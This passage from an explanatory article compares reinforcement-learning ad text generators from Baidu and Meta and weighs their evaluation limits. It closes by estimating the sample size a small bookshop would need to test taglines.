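| The above, plus accuracy, relevance and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties on individual tokens | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

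Rewarding predicted conversions more than tripled them, but the advertisements became more alike and less accurate, relevant or compliant. When all the rewards were used together, the gain in predicted conversions was less than half as large. Misleading text may really sell more, or the evaluator may have overrated it. Which is true can't be determined from predicted scores, but a platform wouldn't want to run misleading text in either case.

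The last row shows Baidu's version of GRPO, which penalises only the banned word or overused phrase. In ordinary GRPO, one banned word makes the whole draft less likely. The generator did slightly better with Baidu's version on all three measures in the table. However, the variety score counts the same overused phrases that training penalised, so the penalty itself partly explains a high score on that measure.

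On Baidu's live platform, the full system produced 9.19% more conversions per impression than an older generator. A newer model trained only to imitate good advertisements produced 5.25% more than the same older generator, so reinforcement learning seems to have added about 3.7%. The paper calls the improvement statistically significant but doesn't report how long the test ran or how many people saw the advertisements. Even so, conversions are closer than clicks to what advertisers care about.

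None of these measures captures brand value. Meta's trial excluded brand advertisements, which aim to make people aware of a company rather than get an immediate response. Taglines often have the same purpose. Someone might see a bookshop's tagline ten times without clicking, then think of the shop a month later when they need a present. A click-based reward would count all ten impressions as failures.

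The AdLlama trial didn't measure creativity. Jiang and colleagues note that text that performs well may be less creative, and that users also benefit from variety across the platform. Ten weeks may be too short to show whether readers tire of similar wording. Advertisers in the two groups also competed for the same users' attention, so some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have been diverted from other advertisements. If so, the gain would shrink once every advertiser had the tool.

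All the trial's authors are current or former Meta employees, and Meta earns its money from advertising. The trial's randomisation and size make its result more credible than an ordinary company claim, but an independent team would need Meta's cooperation to repeat it.

The texts were also much longer than taglines. Meta's evaluator was trained on texts of at least 100 characters, and the longest of the bookshop's four lines has 39. Nextdoor's subject lines and Alibaba's product titles are closer in length, but they describe a particular post or product, whereas a tagline has to represent the whole business for years.

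A small business would struggle to run such a test itself. The bookshop would need about 118,000 impressions for each of two taglines to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click-through rate from 3.0% to 3.2% at the usual 5% significance level. It could detect a much larger difference with far fewer impressions, but good taglines for the same shop are unlikely to differ that much in clicks.
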